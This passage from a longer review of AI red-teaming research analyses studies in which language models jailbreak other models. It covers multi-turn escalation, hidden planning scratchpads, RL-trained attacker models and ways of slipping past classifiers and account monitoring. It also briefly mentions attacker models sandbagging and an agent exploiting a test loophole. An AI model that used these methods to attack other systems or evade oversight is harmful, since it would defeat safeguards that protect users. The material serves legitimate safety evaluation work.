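One breach leads to many only if the attacking model keeps complying, the target can be jailbroken, and nothing outside the two models interferes. The June version of Sonnet did not meet the first condition. A developer could try to make the refusal to attack equally durable in every release, but this would hinder legitimate users. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition and found that models refused 12.2% of them. Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without such words. Those users wanted help defending computer networks, not writing jailbreaks, but a developer's own red teamers would run into the same problem.

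Developers can also strengthen the target, for instance through adversarial training as in *GPT-Red* (2026), where the defender trains against attacks written by another model. In *ADVERSA*, only 4 of 15 conversations with newer targets (Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2) ended in a jailbreak. That sample is small, and the test used a different attacker and far fewer attempts per request, so the result can't be compared with J2's 93%. Four successes in 15 is still a high rate if an attacker can try again.

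Safeguard classifiers are a more serious obstacle to the inference. J2 works by changing what one model will do, and the conversation that does this has no effect on a separate classifier. A classifier that checks the target's output can block a harmful answer even if the question looked innocent. Another could screen the attacker's side, where the planning stage openly states the harmful goal and the intended deception. Kritz and colleagues tested refusal-trained models without adding a separate classifier, so their experiment doesn't show how much protection one would provide. The rejections that stopped Jailbreak-Zero on GPT-5 with medium reasoning suggest that a layer of this kind can matter a great deal. An attacker that learns from its failures might also learn to get past a classifier, especially if the service reports when it blocks a message.

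Account monitoring can counter this method because the method needs many attempts. When Sonnet attacked a copy of itself, it failed on 171 requests with up to 90 conversations each, or as many as 15,390 failed conversations, many of them about the same forbidden subject. A provider that suspends accounts after a few dozen such conversations would stop most of the search before it finished, and would also prevent some of the successes that came only in late cycles. The self-attack is in one respect the easiest version to catch, because a single company hosts both models and could match the attacker's drafts to the messages that reach the target. If the models belong to different companies, each company sees only half of the exchange. An adversary can also spread the work over many accounts.

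Monitoring and refusal training don't restrain an attacker model that someone runs on their own hardware. If the weights are public, the user can train away the refusals instead of persuading the model to help. In early 2025, Kritz and colleagues considered this a poor substitute for jailbreaking a closed model, because it limited adversaries to models with removable safeguards and attacking skill seemed to rise with reasoning ability. As public models improve, adversaries gain less from jailbreaking closed ones, and defense depends more on the safeguards around the target.

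## The 2026 study of reasoning models given one instruction

Scale AI's red teamer first had to persuade each model to act as an attacker. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) instead assigned the role in a system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before a conversation starts. Their study, *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, used four reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in written steps before answering. The models then attacked nine targets without further help. The study appeared in *Nature Communications* in February 2026 with a headline success rate of 97.14%.

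### The set-up

The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 3 Mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. The targets were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 30B, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

The team generated 70 harmful requests with Grok 3 and checked them by hand. The requests fell into seven categories: violence, cybercrime, other illegal activities, drugs, self-harm, poison, and weapons and explosives. The team put each request in the attacker's system prompt and never sent it directly to the target. Each conversation opened with a neutral greeting and ran for ten turns. The target received the whole conversation at every turn, so an attacker could begin with harmless messages and escalate gradually. It could plan its next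 move in a scratchpad hidden from the target. Unlike the J2 attackers, these models got no verdicts from a judge along the way and no second attempt at the same target.

The system prompt explained that the attack would run over several turns, gave guidance on handling refusals and suggested persuasive strategies. Hagendorff and colleagues had refined it through extensive pretesting. When they cut it down to a brief order to jailbreak the target, the attacker seemed unable to succeed. The persuasion in the conversations, such as building rapport or presenting a request as educational, came largely from the prompt's suggestions, and they saw "little additional creativity". Their claim that jailbreaking is now accessible to non-experts therefore assumes that the non-expert has a prompt of this quality. Writing the prompt took skill and testing, but they then used the same text with four attackers,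 nine targets and 70 requests.

Three models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3) scored every reply for harm from 0 to 5. The team reserved 5 for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, and counted only a 5 as a jailbreak. They report the average of the three scores, so a top score presumably means all three judges gave a 5.

### What 97.14% counts

The success rate is the share of the benchmark's 70 requests that reached the top harm score at least once. It was 97.14%, or 68 requests.

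Each request had many chances to count. The team reports 25,200 prompts to the targets, which is exactly

70 requests × 4 attackers × 9 targets × 10 turns,

so each attacker tried each request once on each target. That makes 36 conversations and 360 replies per request, and a single top-scoring reply among the 360 was enough. Chouldechova and colleagues object to the term "attack success rate" for this reason, because such figures usually count the goals that an attacker reached and not the attacks that worked.

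The chance that any one conversation succeeds is much lower. If every conversation had the same independent 9.4% chance, there would be a 97% chance of at least one success in 36 conversations. The true average is at least about 10%. The seven of nine targets with published rates gave top-scoring replies on 255 combinations of target and request, and each of those needed at least one successful conversation, so at least 255 of the 2,520 conversations succeeded. The average can't be much above half, even if the other two targets gave top-scoring replies as often as possible, because several targets resisted most requests and Qwen3 235B succeeded on only nine.

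The headline figure is relevant to someone who wants a forbidden answer and doesn't care which model provides it. That person needs only one combination that works, and there was at least one for 68 of the 70 requests. But a single weak target, DeepSeek-V3, gave top-scoring replies on 63 of those requests, so the other eight targets together added only five.

Secondary accounts tend to give the success rate without saying what it is a rate of. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, a survey first posted in 2024 and since updated, reports a "97.14% overall success rate" with no such explanation, so a reader could easily take it to mean that 97 of every 100 attacks work.

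### The attackers

In a preprint with the same title, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave 95% confidence intervals for the separate rates. In the table below, an attacker gets credit for a request if any of the nine targets gave a top-scoring reply. Refusals are out of 6,300 replies per attacker.

| Attacker | Requests (of 70) | Rate | 95% interval | Mean harm score | Refusals by targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
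| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 90.00% | 80.8–95.1% | 1.845 | 1,236 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 61 | 87.14% | 77.3–93.1% | 2.192 | 1,014 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 71.43% | 60.0–80.7% | 1.704 | 801 |
| Qwen3 235B | 9 | 12.86% | 6.9–22.7% | 0.550 | 2,003 |

R1 led Grok 3 Mini by two requests, which is far too small a gap to rank them. The models differed more in what they did after the target gave a harmful answer. R1 often withdrew. In some conversations it cited ethical or safety concerns, apparently because its own refusal training had taken effect, and in others it began summarising the target's answers instead of asking for more. Gemini typically thanked the target and stopped asking questions. Grok 3 Mini went on to ask for deeper explanations and practical applications, which is why it had the highest mean harm score.

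R1's withdrawals hardly affected its success rate, because they came after a top-scoring reply and one such reply was enough. They would matter to someone who needed a series of answers. Like the J2 attackers, R1 still sometimes refused after accepting the role, but a refusal that comes after the harmful answer doesn't help a developer who wants to stop a model from attacking others.

Qwen3 235B failed for reasons that have little to do with persuasive skill. It often told the target what it was going to ask or explained its strategy, despite an instruction to keep this hidden, which let the target refuse. It also confused the two roles and tried to prevent a jailbreak instead of carrying one out. Hagendorff and colleagues treat this as a misunderstanding of the task, but it could equally be a disguised refusal. The J2 experiment left the same possibility open for GPT-4o. Only a test of Qwen3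 without its refusal training could distinguish the two explanations.

### The targets

For each target, the rate is the share of requests on which at least one of the four attackers obtained a top-scoring reply.

| Target | Requests (of 70) | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63 | 90.00% | 80.8–95.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 71.43% | 59.9–80.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 50 | 71.43% | 59.9–80.7% |
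| GPT-4o | 43 | 61.43% | 49.7–72.0% |
| o4-mini | 24 | 34.29% | 24.3–46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23 | 32.86% | 23.0–44.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2 | 2.86% | 0.8–9.8% |

The article's main text gives no rate for Grok 3 or Llama 4 Maverick. The targets' rates are not directly comparable with the attackers', because each target faced four conversations per request while each attacker had nine. The 90% rates for R1 as an attacker and DeepSeek-V3 as a target don't mean that R1 succeeded against DeepSeek-V3 90% of the time. The targets' rates do imply that no attacker, including R1, succeeded against Claude on more than two requests.

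The difference in results between targets is probably the study's most useful finding. The same four attackers, given the same instructions, succeeded on 63 requests against one target and on two against another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that an attack that succeeds against safe and unsafe models alike can't be used to distinguish them, however high its success rate. Because these attackers' results did differ between targets, their failure against Claude is evidence that Claude resists this sort of attack, though not that it resists others.

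Claude also didn't appear especially resistant when the team sent the requests directly. Its mean harm score was 0.457, the third highest of the nine targets, behind Grok 3 (0.557) and DeepSeek-V3 (0.519). All three scores are low, and the differences may be noise. Still, direct requests alone would have given a tester no reason to expect that attackers would succeed against DeepSeek-V3 on 63 requests and against Claude on two.

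### How far to trust the top scores

The three judges broadly agreed on how harmful the replies were. Their intraclass correlation, which measures the consistency of ratings along a scale, averaged 0.883. They agreed only moderately on exact scores, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.516 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa is more relevant here because the success rate depends on whether a reply scored exactly 5.

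As a further check, the three researchers scored 100 randomly chosen replies themselves, and their average scores closely matched the judges' (an intraclass correlation of 0.925). But top scores were rare, ranging across categories from 2.31% of replies on drugs to 7.89% on cybercrime. A random sample of 100 would contain only about two to eight of them, so the check provides little evidence of how reliably the judges scored the replies that count as jailbreaks, though it provides strong evidence for ordinary replies.

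Mistaken top scores could greatly inflate the headline figure. Each request drew 360 replies, and if each reply had a 1% chance of wrongly getting a top score, about 97% of requests would have at least one such error. The results for Claude suggest that the judges' error rate was lower than that. Claude gave the attackers 2,800 replies, and none of the 2,720 replies to 68 of the requests got a top score. However, Claude refused in about half of its replies, and refusals are easy to judge. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each target, but the article's agreement figures combine the targets.

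The strict threshold of 5 probably excludes many conversations that still produced material a developer would want to block, since R1's highest scores averaged 4.019.

### Whether reasoning made the difference

Hagendorff and colleagues ran two control experiments. In the first, they sent the 70 requests directly to the target models. DeepSeek-V3 gave the most top-scoring replies, on three of the 70 requests (4.28%).

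This control gave each target one message per request, while the main experiment gave it forty, so some of the difference comes from the number of tries. But the conversations clearly added something too. Even if the four attackers had divided DeepSeek-V3's 63 failures evenly, with no overlap, each would have succeeded on about 16 requests with one conversation per request, five times as many as succeeded when sent directly.

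The second control, which the 2025 preprint did not include, replaced the reasoning attacker with DeepSeek-V3, a model without reasoning training. The team chose it because its weak safety training made it unlikely to refuse the role. They gave it the same system prompt and a random subset of the requests. Only four of the 900 replies got a top score, and the mean harm score was 0.885. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that advanced reasoning is "indeed essential" for high success rates.

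DeepSeek-V3's four successes are counted in replies, whereas the headline figure counts requests. The 900 replies came from ten requests, each tried on nine targets for ten turns. Counted by request, DeepSeek-V3's success rate would be between 10%, if all four top-scoring replies concerned the same request, and 40%, if each concerned a different one. Even 40% is far below R1's 90%, so the gap between the two DeepSeek models is real, but it is much narrower than comparing 4 in 900 with 90% would suggest.

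R1 and V3 make a good comparison because DeepSeek built them on the same base model. But one pair is weak support for a general claim about reasoning, and other results in the study count against it. Qwen3 235B is also a reasoning model, yet its mean harm score of 0.550 was lower than V3's, and its 12.86% success rate is near the bottom of V3's possible range. Reasoning may contribute to a model's success at jailbreaking, but it wasn't sufficient on its own.

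Other research also suggests that attackers don't need reasoning training. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading J2 attackers, were not reasoning models, and each jailbroke GPT-4o on more than 90% of requests. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) used 22 attackers from older families without reasoning training and found that success rose with general ability. R1 is more capable than V3 in many respects, so general ability could explain part of its advantage.

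Both of those experiments let the attacker try repeatedly and gave it feedback from a judge. A reasoning model may be able to replace some of that help by using its scratchpad to consider what went wrong and plan the next message. The result from the second control would then apply only to set-ups like this one, where the attacker gets a single conversation and no feedback. This interpretation is narrower than the published conclusion, but it fits all the evidence better.

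*MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn attacks, points out that one method can outperform another because of better prompts, a better policy for when to retry or change direction, or a larger search budget. The second control held the system prompt and the number of turns constant. It did not show whether R1 wrote more persuasive messages or only kept to its plan more reliably. The pretesting may also have produced a prompt that especially suits reasoning models. A cleaner test would give the same requests to one model with its reasoning switched on and off, which Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B both allow.

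### A reminder added to every message

The team also tested a defence. They added a fixed passage to the end of every message to the target, telling it to refuse firmly if any earlier message had requested, encouraged or escalated harmful behaviour. In a gradual attack, each message may look acceptable after the one before, so the added passage directs the target to consider the whole conversation.

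R1 attacked the protected targets using ten randomly chosen requests, for a total of 900 prompts. Five of these prompts got a reply with the top score. The average of the highest scores fell from 4.019 to 2.552, and the mean harm score fell from 1.844 to 0.855.

The five successes could again have come from as few as one request or as many as five, which is 10% to 50% of the ten, compared with 90% for R1 in the main experiment. The earlier averages also seem to cover all 70 requests, so the ten used on the protected targets may have been easier or harder than the full set. The drop is large enough that the protection very likely helped. But the average highest score was still above 2.5, so many conversations produced something harmful, even if not the full instructions that earn a 5.

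Hagendorff and colleagues did not measure how much the passage reduces helpfulness, and leave that to later research. The reduction could be considerable, because the rule covers anything said earlier in the conversation. A nurse who asks about a fatal overdose and then about treating one might be refused for the rest of the session. Any defence can achieve a low attack success rate by refusing a great deal, so the rate of 5 in 900 can't be judged until someone tests the same passage on legitimate conversations about sensitive subjects. An attacker whose instructions took the passage into account might also do better than R1 did.

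The article also mentions using judge models to screen the target's replies, but cites high expected computing costs and impractical delays. That may apply to three large general-purpose models, but a small classifier trained for the purpose would be faster and cheaper.

### The "alignment regression" claim

Hagendorff and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, which they call alignment regression. As models get better at reasoning and planning, they also get better at breaking other models' safeguards. Each generation can therefore undermine the protections of earlier, less capable ones, and successive generations may "erode rather than strengthen alignment". If nobody intervenes, the resulting feedback loop could make models as a whole less secure. The researchers contrast this with the expectation that more capable models will be easier to align.

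The introduction says that the findings foreshadow such a regression, while the discussion says that they document one. Only the first claim is defensible, because a regression is a change over time and the experiment compared four attackers that four different companies released within a few months of one another. It included no earlier generation of reasoning models and no measure of general ability. Even within this small group, success doesn't clearly rise with capability. Grok 3 Mini, the small version of its family, nearly matched the best attacker, and the very large Qwen3 235B came last.

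The claim also requires that defences fail to keep up, and the targets' results give this little support. Claude 4 Sonnet, one of the newest targets, was by far the hardest to jailbreak. Age doesn't explain the rest of the order either. Llama 3.1 70B came out in 2024 and has no reasoning training, yet attackers succeeded on 23 requests against it and 50 against the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. Developers' choices about safety training are a more likely explanation. Panfilov and colleagues also found that models of similar size and generation differ in robustness, and they advise developers that safety tuning is worthwhile.

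Tests by human experts suggest the same thing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes two models released six months apart, one of which took experts 40 times as long to jailbreak for biological misuse as the other. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies gives what is probably the same comparison as a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours, and attributes such gains to engineering investment. He reports that scores on capability benchmarks explain less than 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). If so, greater capability neither makes models safer, as the optimists hoped, nor makes them less safe.

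None of this makes the newer models secure. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and the improvements it saw were limited to certain models and kinds of request. Hagendorff and colleagues believe that a better system prompt would have raised the success rates in the 2026 study. They suggest that longer conversations might have done so too, although their own trials with more than ten turns brought no improvement. Other limits they state may make the results look too strong. They could not verify that the harmful answers were correct, and they concede that whether someone could carry out the instructions is a subjective judgment.

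A weaker version of the claim holds up despite these objections. An old model still in use may well become easier to jailbreak without any change to its weights, because its safeguards stay the same unless its developer updates them, while the attackers available to the public keep improving. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, before any of the four attackers existed, and by 2025 they could obtain top-scoring replies from it on 43 of 70 requests with one conversation each. Showing that alignment itself is regressing would require evidence that new models are easier for the attackers of their day to jailbreak than old models were for theirs, and the study has no data on that.

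## How attack success depends on the capability gap

The four attackers in the 2026 study had very different success rates, but Hagendorff and colleagues had no measure of general ability that might explain why. Panfilov and colleagues had used such a measure in 2025, with many more models. They ran over 600 pairings of an attacker model with a target model and related the success rate to the capability gap, the difference in general ability between the two. They called this relation a scaling law in the first version of their paper but now call it a trend, which fits the data better.

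### Attackers, targets and scores

The attackers were 22 open-weight models from the Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen families, ranging from half a billion to 72 billion parameters. To measure skill rather than willingness, the team first trained them briefly to stop refusing. After that training, attackers told to get a forbidden answer out of another model tended to write the answer themselves, so the team added a second round of training on ordinary instructions.

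The same models served as targets with their refusal training intact, alongside closed models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. All targets received the same safety instructions in their system prompt.

Panfilov and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from engineering to law, on which guessing scores about 11%. The attackers scored between 15% and 62%. Removing the refusals changed these scores by at most four points, but it lowered some models' scores on a separate test of following instructions by up to 18 points. The team counted badly formatted attempts as failures, so some attackers may have done worse than one would expect from their exam scores.

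Each attacker tried 50 HarmBench requests using up to four published attack methods, with about 25 attempts per request for each method. The success rate for each attacker-target pair is the share of requests on which the best method for that pair succeeded at least once. A judge not used in the attacks made the final decision on what counted as a success.

### The fitted relation

Panfilov and colleagues first convert every percentage to log-odds. For a proportion p,

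logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. A plain difference in scores would treat a rise from 20% to 30% as equal to a rise from 89% to 99%, though the second probably reflects a larger gain in ability. The logit gives it more weight. The capability gap δ is then

δ = logit(a) − logit(t),

where a is the attacker's MMLU-Pro score and t is the target's. A positive δ means that the attacker is the more capable model. If S is the success rate, the fitted line is

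logit(S) = kδ + b.

The slope k measures how strongly success depends on the gap, and b sets the success rate when the two models are equally capable. The team fitted a separate line for each target and reported a median line with k = 1.73 and b = −0.79.

Take Qwen 2.5 72B as the attacker, with a score of 0.62, and Llama 3.1 8B as the target, with a score of 0.41. Their logits are 0.49 and −0.36, so δ = 0.85. The line gives

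logit(S) = 1.73 × 0.85 − 0.79 = 0.68,

and converting back gives S = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.68)), or about 66%. If the two models swap roles, δ is about −0.94 and the predicted rate falls to 8%. Two equally capable models give 31%. To succeed on half the requests against a target that scores 50%, an attacker needs a score of about 61%.

The relation can also be used to estimate how much easier a deployed model becomes to jailbreak as attackers improve, even though its own weights stay the same. Suppose the target and the best public attacker both score 62%. If someone releases an open model that scores 80%, the predicted success rate rises from 31% to 68%. Panfilov and colleagues therefore advise developers to retest deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model appears, and to measure how well a new model attacks others before releasing it.

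### How well the line fits

An attacker's average success across targets correlates strongly with its exam score (rank correlation above 0.84). The lines for individual targets fit less closely. When the team compared ways of defining the gap, lines based on this definition explained an average of 64% of the variation in the log-odds of success, and less than half for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The level of the curve is also less certain than its slope. An appendix lists separate fits for 27 targets, apparently carried over from the paper's first version, and b is positive for 19 of them. Without the four models that the team treats as outliers, the median b in that list is 1.23. At that value, an attacker would succeed on 77% of requests against an equally capable target, instead of 31%. The two figures can't both describe a typical target, so the predicted rates above are better for comparing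 pairs than for estimating any one system's risk.

The four outliers are early Llama models that resisted far more capable attackers. According to the appendix, an equally capable attacker would succeed on about 2% of requests against Llama 2 7B and 94% against Qwen 2.5 7B, a model of the same size. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that the Llama 2 models refuse too many requests, including harmless ones, and that Llama 3 8B had adversarial training. Safety training can evidently outweigh a large difference in ability, which helps reconcile the study with Davies's finding that capability scores explain less than a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. The capability gap is a reasonable guide to how attack success against one target changes as attackers improve, but it doesn't reliably show which of two targets is safer.

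The sharp fall in success against the strongest targets may be partly an artefact. To save money, the team tested closed models with fewer kinds of attack than open ones, leaving out two of the four methods and using a third only with the best attackers. The exam scores may not be comparable either. The open models took the exam without reasoning step by step, while the closed models' scores came from published results that probably allowed it, which would overstate the capability gap. But open targets from the Qwen, Mistral and Vicuna families show a similar curve, so these problems can't explain all of the decline.

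The team repeated part of the experiment on ClearHarm, a set of requests related to catastrophic risks. Every attacker did better on it than on HarmBench, and more capable attackers again succeeded more often. The success rate for any attacker and target therefore depends heavily on which requests are used, but the direction of the trend does not seem to.

### Which abilities predict success

Success correlated most strongly with the attackers' scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, and less with those in science, engineering and mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that good attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasion, as human con artists do. They recommend that developers test how well models persuade and manipulate, which gets less attention than dangerous technical knowledge.

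This explanation is plausible but weakly supported. Capable models do well in nearly every subject, so all the correlations are high and the comparison rests on the differences between them. Multiple-choice questions about psychology also don't measure persuasion. The technical scores may correlate less with attack success because they are noisier, whether or not persuasion matters. The training that removed refusals raised one Qwen model's chemistry score by 18 points and another's engineering score by 17, although it is very unlikely to have taught them chemistry or engineering. Psychology scores moved by seven points at most.

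A better judge, the model that scores attempts during the attack, didn't make up for a weaker attacker. The team kept two attackers fixed and changed the judge. Stronger judges were better at choosing the most promising prompt, which helps if the tester can use only one. But the share of requests on which at least one of 25 attempts succeeded hardly changed. A tester who can check every attempt afterwards should therefore spend money on a better attacker rather than a better judge.

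### Human testers against improving targets

People who test models by hand don't become more capable with each new release. Panfilov and colleagues treat a human red teamer as an attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 89.8% and use the median line to predict how that person would fare as targets improve. The formula gives these values:

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Capability gap δ | Predicted success rate |
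|---|---|---|
| 62% | 1.69 | 89% |
| 89.8% | 0 | 31% |
| 95% | −0.77 | 11% |
| 99% | −2.42 | under 1% |

This is a long extrapolation. The best attacker in the data scored 62%, and no human took part in the experiment. An exam score is a doubtful measure of a person's skill at jailbreaking, since an expert red teamer may know little about chemistry or law. People can reuse a weakness they found while working on an earlier request, whereas the attackers in this study started afresh each time. The curve also depends on the attack method, and the stronger methods in the study succeeded across a wider gap.

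Evidence from real tests is mixed. The UK AI Security Institute's experts took much longer to jailbreak some newer systems, as the forecast would suggest, but they still succeeded against every one. Davies attributes the delay to work on safeguards, not to greater general ability.

If the forecast is even roughly right, a developer whose human red teamers find nothing may have a robust model, or one that is more capable than its testers but would still yield to a stronger attacker. Panfilov and colleagues expect automated red teaming to take over for this reason. But a capable attacker model might deliberately underperform, a problem they mention only briefly, and its developers would have to notice.

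### Whether training can replace general ability

Panfilov and colleagues measure each attacker's ability by its exam score. They acknowledge that this can't account for a modestly capable model trained specifically to write jailbreaks, and add that attackers trained against a particular target often do poorly against newer ones.

Researchers at Transluce, an AI research organisation, had been training such specialists. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained models to search for prompts that make a target behave in a specified way, such as giving false or harmful answers. In a later project, Transluce used small open models to attack frontier models. The researchers gave a frontier model starter examples and had it write the 48 test tasks, which concerned weapons of mass destruction, explosives and illegal drugs. Gopher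 had been used in a similar way to extend lists of questions in 2022.

Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, reused 47 of these tasks. They trained an attacker, Qwen3.5 9B, with reinforcement learning on eight tasks, using three training methods, and tested it on the other 39. The targets were Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, both with public weights. The success rates below are shares of single attempts, so a given rate is much harder to achieve than the same rate with 25 tries per request.

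| Training method | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Reward based on Transluce's earlier work | 60.0% | 62.8% |
| Curriculum of progressively harder targets | 44.2% | 54.3% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 7.0% | 56.4% |

A 9-billion-parameter model can learn to jailbreak models three and thirteen times its size, including on requests that weren't in its training data. But a smaller model isn't necessarily less capable, and this attacker belongs to a recent generation. Without exam scores for the three models, it's impossible to tell whether there was a capability gap or how large it was.

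Comparing the attacker before and after training is a better test of whether training matters. In another experiment, Burzyński and colleagues chose tasks on which a version of the attacker without reinforcement learning had failed in thousands of attempts, then trained a separate attacker for each task. With the curriculum, the average success rate per attempt against gpt-oss-120b was between 26% and 61% on the four tasks chosen for that target. Against Gemma, the averages ranged from below 1% to 50%, and some training runs produced no successes at all. This training is unlikely to have made the model much better at chemistry or law, so most of the improvement is probably in a skill that exam scores don't measure.

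The training method affected the results in ways that nobody has fully explained. The reward based on Transluce's work was the best of the three when the attacker learned several tasks together, but almost always failed when the attacker learned one task at a time. In the failed runs, the attacker often kept refusing to write jailbreaks. Removing its refusals beforehand led to success in only one of three further runs. Plain reinforcement learning did well against gpt-oss-120b when the attacker learned several tasks together, which fits Transluce's suggestion that easier tasks prepare an attacker for harder ones.

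The judge is a weak point in all these results. The judge model, gpt-oss-120b, was also one of the targets, and it tended to score its own answers higher than other models did. Different judges agreed on 78% to 90% of verdicts. No chemist checked whether the instructions would work.

Training can therefore make up for some lack of general ability, at least when the attacker's trainer can use the target's weights. A training run on several tasks costs about $200. The curriculum requires altering the target's weights, so it can't be used directly against a closed model, although Transluce has also trained attackers without such access. A developer who estimates risk only from the general ability of public models will miss these specially trained attackers.

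### Attacks developed on weaker models

An adversary could practise on a small open model, where no provider is watching, and then use the successful attacks on a stronger one. A developer could save money by testing in the same way. Both approaches work only if attacks carry over from weaker models to stronger ones. The capability-gap study didn't measure whether they do, because its attackers worked directly on each target.

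Despite its title, the curriculum paper doesn't provide the missing evidence. The easier targets in its curriculum are versions of the final target with weakened refusals, not less capable models, and presumably have much the same knowledge and reasoning ability as the final target. Its main experiments also test each attacker on the model it trained against, so they don't show whether the attacks would work on a different one.

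In a typical run by Burzyński and colleagues, the attacker's score fell each time training moved from a more compliant version of the target to one that refused more, and recovered after more training. When they used too few intermediate versions, all three runs reached the original target and failed there. If attacks transfer this imperfectly between versions of one model, there is little reason to assume they will transfer easily between models that differ in both ability and safety training.

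Some attacks that work on weaker models do seem to transfer to stronger ones. Jailbreak-Zero did well against GPT-4o and Claude with prompts first screened on smaller stand-in models, though its 30 tries per request make it hard to tell how much the screening helped. Panfilov and colleagues cite the poor record of trained attackers against newer targets, which suggests that transfer is limited. A cleaner experiment would send attacks that succeed on a weak model, unchanged, to a series of stronger models and compare their success rate with that of the same number of untested attacks.

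### Coding agents and the methods they start from

An attacker may also do better because it has more prior work to build on. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents wrote and improved algorithms that search for attacks, instead of writing the jailbreaks themselves. These algorithms need access to the target's weights. *Claudini* scored them by a loss, which is lower when an algorithm is better at forcing a model to produce a chosen text.

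The agents normally started with a library of 33 published methods and their results. For comparison, the researchers also ran them with only one of the methods and internet access. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 with the library and 2.12 without it (lower is better), while GPT-5.5 reached 1.06 with it and 6.03 without it. GPT-5.5 with the library did better than Opus without it, so the supplied methods more than made up for the difference between the agents. Without the library, Opus found another published method online, while GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted the settings of the one it had.

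Most of the progress came from combining and tuning known methods, and new ideas were rare. The library worked like the examples in few-shot prompting, except that the agents could also run experiments and learn from the results. Published attack research evidently makes such agents more effective, although the comparison doesn't show how well they would do without it.

Open-weight agents did not consistently do worse than closed ones. Kimi K2.6, an open model, reached a loss of 0.24 on texts it hadn't seen during development, compared with 0.26 for Opus 4.6, a difference too small to be meaningful. GPT-5.5 reached 2.10, after the researchers excluded a version that exploited a loophole in the test. GLM-5.1, also open, came last at 3.64, worse than the best published method after automatic tuning (2.45). In a second test, against a 70-billion-parameter Meta model trained to resist prompt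 injection, the best algorithms from Kimi and Opus succeeded every time. GPT-5.5's best algorithm succeeded 92% of the time and the best tuned method 82%.

In a comparison of only four agents, two open and two closed, the choice of model mattered more than whether its weights were public. An adversary who runs an open agent like Kimi privately, where no provider can monitor it, therefore loses little or no performance in this kind of work. The algorithms still can't be used directly against closed models because they require the target's weights.

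## Whether a jailbroken model still gives capable help

Most of the success rates so far count answers that a judge considered harmful. Such an answer can still be useless because the model made a mistake, left out a necessary step or invented a chemical. Neither Hagendorff and colleagues nor Burzyński and colleagues could confirm that the instructions their attackers obtained would work.

### The jailbreak tax

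Checking a jailbroken model's harmful instructions takes an expert and may be dangerous. Even an expert can't tell from an answer how much better it would have been without the jailbreak. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by using harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse questions about maths or biology, jailbroke the models, and marked the answers.

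The researchers induced refusals in Meta's Llama 3.1 models with a system prompt or fine-tuning. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they had GPT-4o reword school maths problems to mention bombs or drug trafficking, and Claude's safety training made it refuse 92.8% of them. They also reworded the problems to mention unicorns and magic potions, to check that odd wording alone didn't cause mistakes.

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's accuracy that is lost:

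tax = (B − J) / B,

where B is the model's accuracy before anyone trained or told it to refuse, and J is its accuracy on the questions that it answered after the jailbreak. Refusals don't lower J, so the tax is separate from the success rate.

Llama 3.1 70B normally solves 93.9% of a set of grade-school maths problems. The step-by-step method PAIR reduced that accuracy by up to 91%, to about 8%. The largest loss in the study was 92%. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26% of its accuracy, although PAIR and a related method got it to answer more than 99% of the time. Other attacks, including many-shot jailbreaking, barely lowered accuracy. The refusal training had therefore left the models' ability intact, and the attacks caused the losses.

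The tax had no clear relation to the success rate, so ranking attacks by success can place a less useful attack above a more useful one. For example, an attack that always gets an answer to the maths problems but carries a 91% tax would yield correct answers to about 8% of them. An attack that gets an answer only a fifth of the time but carries no tax would yield correct answers to about 19%.

Nikolić and colleagues also found that the tax was about as high for the largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, as for the one with 8 billion. Harder maths problems didn't consistently increase it either.

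### Newer models keep more of their ability

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) dispute the finding about model size. They tested five Claude models with 28 jailbreaks. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red teamers who had attacked Anthropic's deployed safeguards, and the rest came from published research. Nineteen disguise the request in some kind of code, and the others use methods such as role-play.

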